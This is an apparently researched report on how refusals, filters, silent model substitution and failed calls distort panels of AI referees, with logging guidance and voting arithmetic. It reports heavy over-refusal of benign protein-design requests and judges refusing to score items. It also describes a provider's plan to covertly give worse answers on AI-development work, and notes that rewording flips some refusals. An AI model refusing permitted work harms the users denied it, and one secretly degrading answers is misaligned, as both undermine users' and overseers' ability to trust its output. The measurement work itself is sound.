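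Refusals sometimes change little between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between runs at the equivalent of temperature 0, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. About as many verdicts changed to a refusal as changed from one, so the overall results barely moved. A panel operator could see the same refusal rate in two runs even though the model had refused different papers.

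A hosted model varied much more on a task close to a referee's. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. At temperature 0, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 of 20 identical requests in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in another. In the other runs, it gave a score of about 17. The difference between the two rounds could easily be chance, and the result concerns a single statement, but an operator cannot rely on temperature 0 to get a verdict every time.

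### A simple model of flips

A small calculation shows why noise affects some papers and not others. Suppose that a paper has an underlying risk score s, that a refusal occurs when the measured score exceeds a threshold τ, and that each run adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

refusal probability = Φ((s − τ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is only an illustration, and no provider has published a value for σ.

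| Underlying score | Refusal probability | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ below the threshold | 2% | 4% |
| 1σ below | 16% | 27% |
| 0.5σ below | 31% | 43% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 1σ above | 84% | 27% |
| 2σ above | 98% | 4% |

Noise rarely changes the outcome for a paper whose score is far above or below the threshold. The number of papers that flip therefore depends on how many have scores close to the threshold, relative to σ.

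σ should be very small for a provider filter that checks only the input. The classifier reads the same manuscript each time and does not draw words at random, so only the numerical differences described above can change its decision. The decisions of a filter that checks the model's answer can vary more, because the model may write a different review on each run. One review might quote a dangerous method that another only mentions, so a consistent filter could stop the first and pass the second.

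### Are filters or models less consistent?

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes inconsistent refusals in detail. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories for security flaws. Anthropic had supplied the model without the additional safeguards used in its public models, so Cloudflare attributes the refusals to the model itself.

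Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview at first refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code under analysis was the same. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, and it gave a different answer when the request was framed differently. Even an identical request could have different outcomes across runs. Cloudflare gives no counts, so its account doesn't show how often this happens.

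Understanding AI found that Anthropic's filter flagged "What is protein?" one day and later let it through. The filter looked erratic from outside, but Anthropic could have changed it in between. Only identical requests sent within a short period can show whether a filter is intermittent.

The best evidence comes from *RefusalBench*, the protein-design test in which most of Anthropic's refusals appear to have come from its filter. Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 703 matched pairs of runs, and the two versions made different decisions in only six, three in each direction.

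This figure also indicates how consistent each version was with itself. If one version refuses a request with probability p and the other with probability q, and their runs are independent, the chance that they disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half of the sum in square brackets is the average chance that a version disagrees with itself on two runs. Because (p − q)² cannot be negative, the two versions should disagree with each other at least that often. They disagreed in 6 of 703 cases, or 0.9%, so the average disagreement between two runs of the same version was probably no higher than about that.

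The versions refused nearly all borderline and dual-use requests, so those requests could produce few disagreements. But even if all six disagreements had involved benign requests, they would have made up only 2.6% of the benign pairs. Both versions refused about a third of the benign requests. If every benign request had faced the same one-in-three chance of refusal on each run, 44% of the pairs would have disagreed. Instead, at a temperature of 0.7, the versions refused almost exactly the same requests each time.

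A follow-up test by Weidener and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They sent 12 benign requests five times each to two Anthropic models under several system prompts, and nearly all the refusals in this test were filter notices. Nine of the ten refusal rates, including those from the main test, are exact multiples of one-twelfth, as one would expect if the access path either refused a request on all five runs or answered it on all five.

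Tests of separate safety classifiers also found little variation. *BELLS-O* (2026) sent the same 1,400 prompts to OpenAI's omni-moderation service five times. The service caught 74.1% of the harmful ones, with a variation of 0.1 percentage points. This is an overall rate, so flips in opposite directions on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) measured how often systems changed individual decisions when given the same case again. Researchers had several systems decide whether requests were safe, then sent each case twice more without changes. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 never changed its decision on the one task for which the study reports its stability. A judging system called JEV changed 1.0% of its decisions on one task and none on another. General-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, changed between 4.0% and 8.6%. Evidently, a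 system judging the same case again can change its decision even when it does not refuse.

The results suggest that filters are usually consistent on identical input and that models vary more. However, no published study seems to have sent identical requests repeatedly to a hosted chat model and counted how often its filter changed its decision on each request. *RefusalBench* comes closest, but its published comparison covers two versions of a model and does not fully separate the filter from the model. Anyone could calculate the flip rate for each version from the published answers.

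Consistency alone doesn't prove that a refusal came from a filter. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 runs on the web, each time explaining that a score would give the claims scientific credibility. Through the API, it returned a score of 25 on every run.

### Wording and context

An operator may change the system prompt between a pilot and the full review without expecting it to affect refusals. Weidener and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by sending 36 of their protein-design requests five times each to five models under four alternative setups: no system prompt, a prompt telling the model that it was a senior researcher who should use professional judgement about dual-use risks, one describing the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, and one telling the model to refuse when in doubt.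 The table shows refusal rates for all 36 requests.

| Model | No system prompt | Model as researcher | User as researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

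Refusal rates for Anthropic's models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those for the other models varied by 26.7 to 86.7. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic's filter works largely independently of the system prompt. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Anthropic's models refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four prompts, so only the benign third of the requests could show any change. On those, Sonnet 4.6's refusals rose from 41.7% without a system prompt to 61.7% when the prompt vouched for the user. Weidener and colleagues say the confidence intervals for these two figures do not overlap, but the intervals they report do (30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%), so the size of the increase is uncertain.

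Most of the variation in the other models came from the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro refused nothing under the other three prompts. An operator who adds a general warning about dangerous content to every referee's prompt could therefore lose many verdicts from models that would otherwise have answered.

Mentioning legitimate research can also make refusals more likely. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a test that asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful requests as harmless ones of the same length and technical level. In three runs with fixed settings, adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave poor or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The test was small and informal, and providers have since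 replaced the models, but the result is consistent with Campbell's finding about claims of authorisation.

Refusal rates may also depend on how firmly the prompt demands an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), researchers asked models to label how offensive a text was. When the prompt did not require a label, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time. Models generally refused less when the prompt required one. This made little difference on a logic task with less sensitive content. The models were mostly small and are now old, but an operator can easily test whether strictly requiring a score reduces refusals.

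Rewording affects some requests more than others. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with small wording changes that kept the meaning of each request. These changes flipped more than 20% of refusals for some texts, such as ransom notes for malware, but never got either model to write the malware itself. In the threshold model, the requests for ransom notes were near the threshold and the requests for malware were far above it.

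### Language and location

Panel operators sometimes translate material or send requests from servers in another country. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters, using more than 700,000 answers from 15 models. The researchers translated sensitive statements into 13 languages and used virtual private networks to send them from 12 countries. They counted an answer as moderated if the model refused or gave an evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified reply.

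Models moderated 22.4% of the answers in Portuguese but 33.8% in Zulu. Outright refusals were most common in German, at 13.3%, 6.7 percentage points more than in English. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in Zulu because their training data contains little of it, but they did not test this explanation. Their measure is much broader than refusal. For example, they counted one reply as moderated because the model disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. A referee that gave such a reply might still return a usable verdict.

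The evidence about location is weaker. Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models were available there. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of any model, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. The difference between countries could therefore reflect which models were available in each.

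Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated about 29% of answers to statements about German politics when the requests came from Brazil, 35% when they came from Germany and more than 50% when they came from India. But Lipphardt and colleagues sent each request only once and chose some of the statements at random, so the statements may have differed between countries. Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Brazil and India, but the study does not establish that the provider treated the two countries differently.

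Location affected availability much more directly. At the time of the tests, OpenAI did not offer its models in China, Cuba, Iran or Russia, and Anthropic did not offer its models in China, Cuba or Iran. An operator who sent requests from a country that a provider did not serve would have lost that provider's model as a referee for every paper, however harmless.

### Model and policy updates

*RefusalBench* shows that two updates from the same company can affect refusals very differently. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made nearly identical decisions, but with Opus 4.7 the refusal rate on benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues found 112 matched pairs in which Opus 4.7 refused and Opus 4.6 did not, and only one with the reverse. When they took the majority decision for each request, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none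 that Opus 4.6 refused.

A lower threshold would produce this kind of one-sided change. In the illustrative model, lowering the threshold by 1σ would raise the refusal probability from 31% to 69% for a paper that had been 0.5σ below it, but only from 0.1% to 2% for a paper that had been 3σ below. A retrained classifier would probably have made at least some requests less likely to be refused. Still, the results do not rule out a change in the model's own training.

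An update can also make refusals disappear. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused 9 of 40 runs, while GPT-5.2 Chat refused none of 20. The average score for the pseudo-scientific statement rose from about 17 to 24.5. An operator who upgraded this referee would have received more verdicts, but they would have been more favourable to the same claim.

Providers can change their policies without releasing a new model. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it planned to give worse answers to requests that seemed to be about developing leading AI models, without telling users. Understanding AI reports that after strong criticism, Anthropic announced the next day that it would openly hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If a panel was reviewing machine-learning papers that week, Anthropic's handling of them could have changed while the model's name stayed the same.

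An operator can detect such changes by sending the same small set of test papers at the start and end of a long review. If the panel's other settings have not changed and several decisions move in the same direction, an update is a more likely cause than random variation.

### How many runs a pilot needs

Before using a panel, an operator may want to test whether a referee ever refuses a particular paper. If the model refuses it with probability r on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in n runs is

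1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Refusal probability per run | Chance of seeing a refusal in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five runs are enough to reveal a paper close to the threshold, but they will usually miss a refusal rate of 10%. If all five runs succeed, the refusal rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

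An operator who only wants to know a model's usual decision needs fewer runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run at temperature 0 matched the majority decision from five runs 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1.0, one run matched it 90.3% of the time and three runs 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the tested runs were also counted in the majority.

An operator learns little about how a referee treats other papers by sending it the same one repeatedly, especially if its filter is as consistent as Anthropic's appears to be. In that case, 29 runs of the same manuscript would probably all end the same way. If the referee refuses 10% of such papers, sending 29 different ones once each gives a 95% chance of at least one refusal. With 60 calls, an operator could send 30 papers twice each, ideally on different days, to estimate both how many papers the referee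 refuses and how often its decision on the same paper changes.

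## Recording refusals, substitute models and failed calls

A pilot can measure how often a referee refuses only if the panel's log separates refusals from other outcomes. A referee may return a full or partial verdict, or the model may refuse. A provider filter may block the request before any answer appears or stop the answer midway. Another model may answer through fallback, or the call may fail for technical reasons. The operator can decide later how to count each outcome if the log labels it separately, but not if every missing verdict is recorded as a blank cell.

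### Signals in the response

Providers report some outcomes in machine-readable fields. The table lists the signals from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Stop reasons and fallback* alongside those OpenAI documents for its API.

| Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full verdict | `end_turn` | no error and no reason for an incomplete answer |
| Partial verdict | no separate signal | no separate signal |
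| Model refusal | usually ordinary text with `end_turn` | a refusal item with the model's explanation |
| Filter blocks the input | `refusal`, with no output | `content_filter` |
| Filter stops the answer | `refusal`, after some output | `content_filter` |
| Length limit stops the answer | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | `max_output_tokens` |
| Fallback | another model's name, and a `fallback_message` entry in the usage record | no specific reason code |
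| Technical failure | an HTTP error code in the 400s or 500s | an error object |

Anthropic uses the stop reason `refusal` whether its filter blocks the input or stops the answer, so the operator has to check how much output the model produced to tell which happened. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that in a streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece, the stop reason comes only at the end. A program that saves the score as soon as it arrives could keep a verdict from an answer that the filter later stopped. Anthropic advises customers to discard such partial answers. With OpenAI's `content_filter`, the operator also has to check whether any text came with it.

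When a refusal matches a named policy area, Anthropic gives the category: hacking, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other harms. The category can show that the panel's own prompt caused the refusal. For example, many referee prompts ask for a structured answer with separate fields for reasoning and score, and Anthropic lists a field named "reasoning" as a common trigger of reasoning-extraction refusals. An operator who sees the reasoning-extraction category should change the prompt. Anthropic also attaches a written explanation to refusals but warns that its wording changes, so a program should store the text without relying on it.

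Refusals by the model itself are harder to detect. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on the day it launched the model, states that these refusals also produce the stop reason `refusal`, but Anthropic's newer documentation attributes that stop reason to safety classifiers. Either way, operators can expect some refusals to arrive as ordinary text with a normal stop reason. OpenAI has a separate output type for refusals, which *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* defines as "a refusal from the model", but a model could still decline or evade in its ordinary text.

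Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" catches most of these refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase search with their jury on 150 answers, and the two agreed on 97.3% of them. In all four disagreements, the search had missed a hedged refusal. A panel asks for a score in a fixed format, so an easier check is to read every answer without a score.

Partial verdicts contain a score, so this check misses them. An operator could ask each referee to list the parts of the manuscript it assessed, and store that list with the score. The operator could then see from the log that a referee had skipped the laboratory methods, if the referee reported the omission.

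### Hosts, batches and busy servers

The same model can produce different outcomes through a cloud host than through its developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns a refusal by Claude Fable 5 with the same stop reason and category that Anthropic uses, but fallback works differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains a testing tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect ignores its fallback setting and issues a warning when it reaches Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The same panel code could therefore collect a substitute model's verdict when it calls Anthropic directly but a refusal when it goes through Amazon.

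A host may also run its own filters. Weidener and colleagues recorded filtered-content notices from Amazon's moderation layer as direct refusals, which was reasonable for their purpose but merged the host's decisions with the models'. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has separate codes for filtered content, interventions by a guardrail policy and refusals by a streaming classifier. Other providers, including Google, use different field names, and these change over time. An operator should save the complete response as well as a label. Operators can learn how a provider reports a truncated answer by sending a harmless request with a very low length limit.

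Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together, makes refusals easier to miss. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded", and only the stop reason shows that the item contains no verdict. Anthropic does not offer automatic fallback in batches, and a batched request that specifies it returns an error.

Technical failures and refusals can be mistaken for each other. Claude sometimes ends its turn normally after two or three tokens with no content, typically after using a tool, and Anthropic says that sending the empty answer back does not help. When a request is refused and the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the service returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. A panel could therefore get a verdict on a manuscript from the fallback model in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, even though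 the filter blocked the request both times.

### Which model answered

Anthropic's response includes the name of the model that answered, so the log needs one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered. If the filter blocks a streamed answer midway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so two models write the review. The start of the response gives only the requested model's name, and a later marker shows the handover. Without streaming, the service discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. An operator can therefore keep each review to one model by turning streaming off.

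After a fallback, Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These answers carry no handover marker, because no model declined them, so the usage record is the reliable place to check which model answered. In the apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Someone who pasted ten manuscripts into one chat could get Fable 5's opinion on the first two and another model's on the rest. Starting a new conversation for each manuscript avoids this.

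Some of these signals are recent. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues described a fallback at the start of a streamed answer as "invisible" because no marker appeared in the stream. Customers could already see the fallback if they checked the usage record. Anthropic now puts a marker at the start of the answer.

Tools between the operator and the provider can lose information. In its tool's description, UK AISI states that Anthropic does not report the category of the original refusal once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category inside the handover marker. The tool's description may be out of date, but an operator who had saved only the tool's summary could not tell whether the original request was blocked for biology or for hacking.

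### Claude Fable 5 and the silent restriction

The log should record which model answered, since it may not be the one requested. When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said it would tell users each time this happened.

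The average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to the rate on a particular panel. Anthropic expected most requests on biology and chemistry to fall back, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on a test called ProgramBench. An operator who published the ProgramBench results under Fable 5's name would have mislabelled them, because the system relied on Opus 4.8 throughout.

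Anthropic handled requests about building leading AI models differently, planning to give them worse answers without notice. Its announcement did not mention this, but Understanding AI reports that the plan appeared on page 13 of the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Critics objected that this could stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned.

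Anthropic replaced this plan with open fallback the next day. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which relays other outlets' reports, the company admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also promised a structured refusal reason for customers who call the model from their own programs. It later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it.

By November 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation included a refusal category, `frontier_llm`, for work on competing AI models. Anthropic describes the restricted work as a narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure to train a model across many machines and designing specialised chips. It acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the category, but counts it among those with few false positives and charges for these refusals even when the model has written nothing. A panel that reviews machine-learning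 papers may therefore pay for calls that return no verdict.

Anthropic has also changed where flagged requests go. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 in its apps now fall back to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology filter on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, the same model could have had different filters on different hosts, so an operator would need to know both the date and how the model was accessed to explain a change in refusals.

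### Why a silent substitute is worse than a refusal

After an open refusal, the operator knows which verdict is missing and can report the gap or find another referee. If the provider silently substitutes another model, the operator receives a verdict that looks like any other. Suppose a referee normally finds 90% of the serious errors in a set of papers, but the provider silently gives the 20 sensitive papers in every 100 to a model that finds 70%. If the errors are spread evenly, the overall rate falls only to 86%, which an operator would probably not notice. On the sensitive papers, though, the share of missed errors triples from 10% to 30%.

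The operator may also apply the wrong correction to the substitute. Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each juror's strictness, and there is no reason to expect one model's correction to suit another. If the substitute is already a referee on the panel, its judgment also counts twice, which makes the panel less independent.

Anthropic's original plan for AI research would have been harder to detect than an undisclosed switch of models, because the model name in the response need not have changed and a log can record only what the provider reports. An operator could look for a hidden drop in quality by giving the referee papers from the sensitive field that contain known errors, and comparing its results on those with its results on other papers. This takes many papers if the drop is small.

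If a provider can secretly degrade answers, every verdict on the affected subject is doubtful, including verdicts requested by people with no interest in building a competing model. There is still a plausible argument for secrecy. Understanding AI infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals using Claude to build competing models, and an open refusal shows a rival which requests to reword.

Open fallback does not have this drawback. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal, and for most users it probably is. A panel can also use such an answer, as long as the log records the verdict under the model that gave it.

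### Errors in published evaluations

Researchers can omit refusals from their results by mistake, even when a provider reports them clearly. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found such an error in their own work. They had trained a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese and were comparing it with other models. Claude, as the judge, scored the answers from 1 to 10 in nine categories, including safety.

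The safety category contained six items. Claude refused to score two of them for all six models in the comparison, whatever the model had answered. The evaluation software averaged the remaining four scores and reported the result as the category score, without showing that a third of the items were missing. Menezes and colleagues then searched their earlier reports and found the same refusals in all eight that had used this test.

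The averages were correct for the four items that Claude had scored, and the same two items were missing for every model, so the models were still compared on the same items. But the category covered less than readers would have assumed. The new Manacá model scored 9.00 on safety and a competitor scored 9.75, and Menezes and colleagues warn that four items are too few to separate them. They now print the number of scored items beside each average and report the judge's refusals separately. They could correct the old reports because the refusal signal was still in their files.

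Some software makes the opposite mistake and turns a refusal into a low score. By default, Inspect scores a refused answer like any other, and UK AISI warns that it typically gets zero, which looks the same as a real failure at the task. Operators can turn on a setting that raises an error instead, but if the other settings are left at their defaults, the first refusal then stops the whole evaluation.

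A judge can also label an answer as missing when it isn't. This happened when Weidener and colleagues tested how system prompts affect refusals on protein-design requests. Two of their usual three judges were unavailable, so they used Writer's Palmyra X5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B alongside AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large. Palmyra labelled 1,335 of 2,298 answers (58.1%) as non-responsive, while Jamba gave that label to 17.3% of the same answers and Llama to 10.5%. When the researchers read the affected answers, they found long technical texts.

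The voting rule made this error more damaging. Three-way splits went to the strictest label, and "non-responsive" ranked as the strictest, so Palmyra could decide such a split by itself. Weidener and colleagues therefore excluded non-responsive answers from the refusal rates for this test, disclosed the change and published the figures under both definitions. The change barely affected Anthropic's models, whose filter notices never went to a judge.

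*RefusalBench* gives DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign requests in its main test as 0.4% in one place and 11.9% in another, apparently because the higher figure includes non-responsive answers. A reader who saw only the higher figure would conclude that R1 refuses a fair number of ordinary biology requests. Separate counts for refusals and unusable answers would have prevented the confusion. An operator who uses models as judges to label outcomes should also compare their labels early on and read a sample of the answers wherever one judge's labels differ greatly from the others'.

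### A worked log

The log below is invented. In it, an operator sends a virology manuscript, MS-017, to five referees on 12 November 2026 and gives each the same prompt, which asks for a score from 1 to 5.

| Model requested | Access path | Time (UTC) | Signal | Outcome | Model that answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic API, fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on | 09:02 | `end_turn`, with a `fallback_message` entry | Fallback, category `bio` | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
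| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API, standard access | 09:02 | no error, answer complete | Full verdict | GPT-6 Luna | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google API | 09:03 | normal ending | Partial verdict, methods not assessed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenRouter | 09:03 | normal ending, no score | Model refusal | Kimi K2.6 | none |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral API | 09:04 | error 429, rate limit | Technical failure | none | none |

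A program that kept only the numbers would report a mean of 3.7 from three referees. The log shows that only GPT-6 Luna gave a full verdict under its own name. The operator can also see from the log that the request to Mistral Large 3 is worth retrying later, whereas Kimi K2.6 may well refuse it again.

The access path should include any special permissions on the account, because a colleague with a different account might not get the same outcome. OpenAI reports in each response whether the customer has standard access for cybersecurity work or belongs to one of two special programmes. The full log should also include the exact version name of each model, the prompt and its version, the settings, the provider's request number and the complete response.

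Some operators will also need a label for manuscripts they chose not to send. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers withheld confidential prompts for this reason. A panel that reviews unpublished papers may face the same choice. If the operator withholds a manuscript, the missing review is the result of that decision and not a refusal.

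Each attempt should have its own row. If Kimi K2.6 refuses a manuscript but scores it when the operator resends it the next day, a program that overwrites the first row would erase the evidence that the model flipped.

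## Calculating what missing verdicts do to the result

Suppose five referees would reject a manuscript 3–2, but two of the three that would vote against it refuse to review it. The operator counts only the votes that arrived, and the panel accepts the manuscript 2–1. The result changed because both refusals came from the same side, even though no referee changed its opinion. A different voting rule or way of counting refusals could have produced a different result.

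### Majority, unanimity and mean score

To compare the rules, suppose the five referees would have scored the manuscript 3, 4, 4, 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 or more is a vote to accept. The referees that would have given the 3 and one of the 4s refuse. For the mean in the last row of the table, a refusal counts as a 1 if it is treated as a rejection and as a 10 if it is treated as an approval.

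| Rule | All five answer | Refusals dropped | Refusals counted as rejections | Refusals counted as approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | reject, 3–2 | accept, 2–1 | reject, 3–2 | accept, 4–1 |
| Unanimous approval | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Mean of at least 6 | reject, 5.2 | accept, 6.3 | reject, 4.2 | accept, 7.8 |

Counting refusals as rejections gives the right majority here only because both missing referees would have voted to reject. If two of the approving referees refused on a panel that would otherwise have accepted the paper 3–2, the same policy would produce a 4–1 rejection. The policy also puts this panel's mean one point below its true value, because it replaces the missing scores of 3 and 4 with 1s.

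The unanimous rule rejects the paper in every column because one of the referees that answered voted against it. Under this rule, refusals can change the result only when every referee that answered approves. Suppose four referees approve and the fifth refuses but would have voted to reject. The paper passes if the operator drops the refusal or counts it as an approval. If the operator counts refusals as rejections, any refusal blocks the paper, so a referee that refused as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did in *RefusalBench* would block most harmless papers.

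A refusal can also turn a majority rule into a unanimity rule. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 models respond to users in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Three judge models voted on whether each reply met clinician-approved criteria, and two votes out of three were enough. If one judge had refused, a majority of the remaining two would have required both to agree, which is a stricter test.

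Rein and colleagues gave a zero to empty replies from the models under test, reasoning that silence is not a safe response to someone in crisis. That makes sense when silence is part of the behaviour they want to measure, but a referee's silence is not evidence about the quality of the paper.

### When a missing vote can change a majority

Shu (2026) showed in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that on a panel with an odd number of judges, replacing one vote can change the majority only if the margin is a single vote. Shu had seven models from seven companies judge 3,241 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the panel split 4–3 on 16.2% of them. Replacing any single vote would not have changed the other decisions.

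Dropping a vote changes the margin half as much as reversing it, because it takes a vote from one side without adding one to the other. One refusal turns a 4–3 result into 4–2 or a 3–3 tie. Two refusals reverse a 4–3 result, making it 2–3, only if both come from the majority, and they cannot reverse a wider one. If two of the seven judges refused regardless of their opinions, both would come from the majority in 6 of the 21 possible pairs, or 29%. Since 16.2% of Shu's decisions were 4–3, about 4.6% of all decisions would then have reversed. If both refusals always came from the majority, the full 16.2% would have reversed.

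The close votes were also the least reliable. The panel was right on 62.1% of the 4–3 votes, compared with 82.4% overall.

If one judge on an odd-sized panel refuses, the remaining votes can tie, and the result then depends on the tie-breaking rule. Shu recalculated the results for all seven panels of six, treating ties as "incorrect". Replacing one vote with the result of a partial software test then raised accuracy by 30.1 percentage points on the ties, but by only 0.8 points where the judges had voted 4–2 for "correct". Treating ties as "incorrect" was evidently a poor guess, as one would expect when 80.4% of the code was correct. An operator who didn't expect ties may have left the rule at the software's default.

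The operator can tell whether refusals could have changed a paper's result without guessing how the missing referees would have voted. If one side already has more than half the votes of the full panel, the missing votes could not have changed the result. On a panel of five, a 3–0 vote is therefore settled, but a 2–1 vote could have ended as 4–1 or 2–3.

### How unanimous juries behave

Operators who worry most about accepting bad work may prefer unanimity. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, chose it for reviewing AI-written database queries because a wrong query can corrupt later decisions without anyone noticing, while a wrongly rejected one only goes to a human. They had six open-weight models each write a query for each of 82 tasks, then ran all 492 queries on ten test databases to see which were correct. Each model then judged the queries, and they calculated which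 queries each possible jury of one to six models would have accepted.

Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Juries of four or five had low and fairly uniform false acceptance rates, but they also accepted fewer correct queries. Because any judge can veto a query, a larger jury can never accept one that a smaller jury drawn from it would reject.

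If a panel requires unanimous approval but drops refusals, sensitive papers face an easier test, even though the operator chose unanimity to be strict. When two of five referees refuse a virology paper, it needs only three approvals, while an ordinary paper in the same batch needs five. Counting refusals as rejections makes the sensitive paper's test much harder.

A formula in *CalibratedRubric* (2026) helps to show the size of the effect. If K judges make independent errors at the same rate ε, the probability that they all agree about one item is

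(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ

If each referee has a 10% error rate and errs independently, five referees would unanimously approve a sound paper 59% of the time, and three would do so 73% of the time. Having three verdicts instead of five would also raise the chance of unanimously approving an unsound paper from 0.001% to 0.1%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so the real risks are probably much higher than either figure.

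Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting or consider refusals. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares unanimity with a three-quarters majority, though its four models solved problems themselves instead of reviewing someone else's work. All four gave the same answer on 53.4% of a set of olympiad problems, and were right on 92.5% of those. At least three agreed on 71.8% of the problems, and were right on 88.8% of those. The looser rule settled many more problems with a modest loss of accuracy. It would also work better when a model refuses, since three matching answers would be enough if the fourth model declined.

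The result depends on which referees refuse as well as how many. Juries of the same size differed considerably in Ullah and Serwadda's tests, and those with weaker models tended to be worse at telling correct queries from incorrect ones.

### The bias of an average over answered papers

Many panels report an average over a whole batch of papers, for example to compare two models or two conference tracks. Let R be 1 if a referee answers a paper and 0 if it refuses. Let Y be the score that the referee gives, or would have given. P(R) is the share of papers it answers, and E stands for the average over all papers. Refused papers add nothing to the average of R × Y, so the mean over the answered papers is

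E[RY] / P(R)

The covariance of R and Y, which measures whether the referee tends to answer the papers it would score highly, is defined as

Cov(R, Y) = E[RY] − P(R) × E[Y]

Dividing by P(R) and rearranging gives the bias:

answered mean − true mean = Cov(R, Y) / P(R)

The same quantity has a form that is easier to use:

bias = share refused × (mean of answered papers − mean of refused papers)

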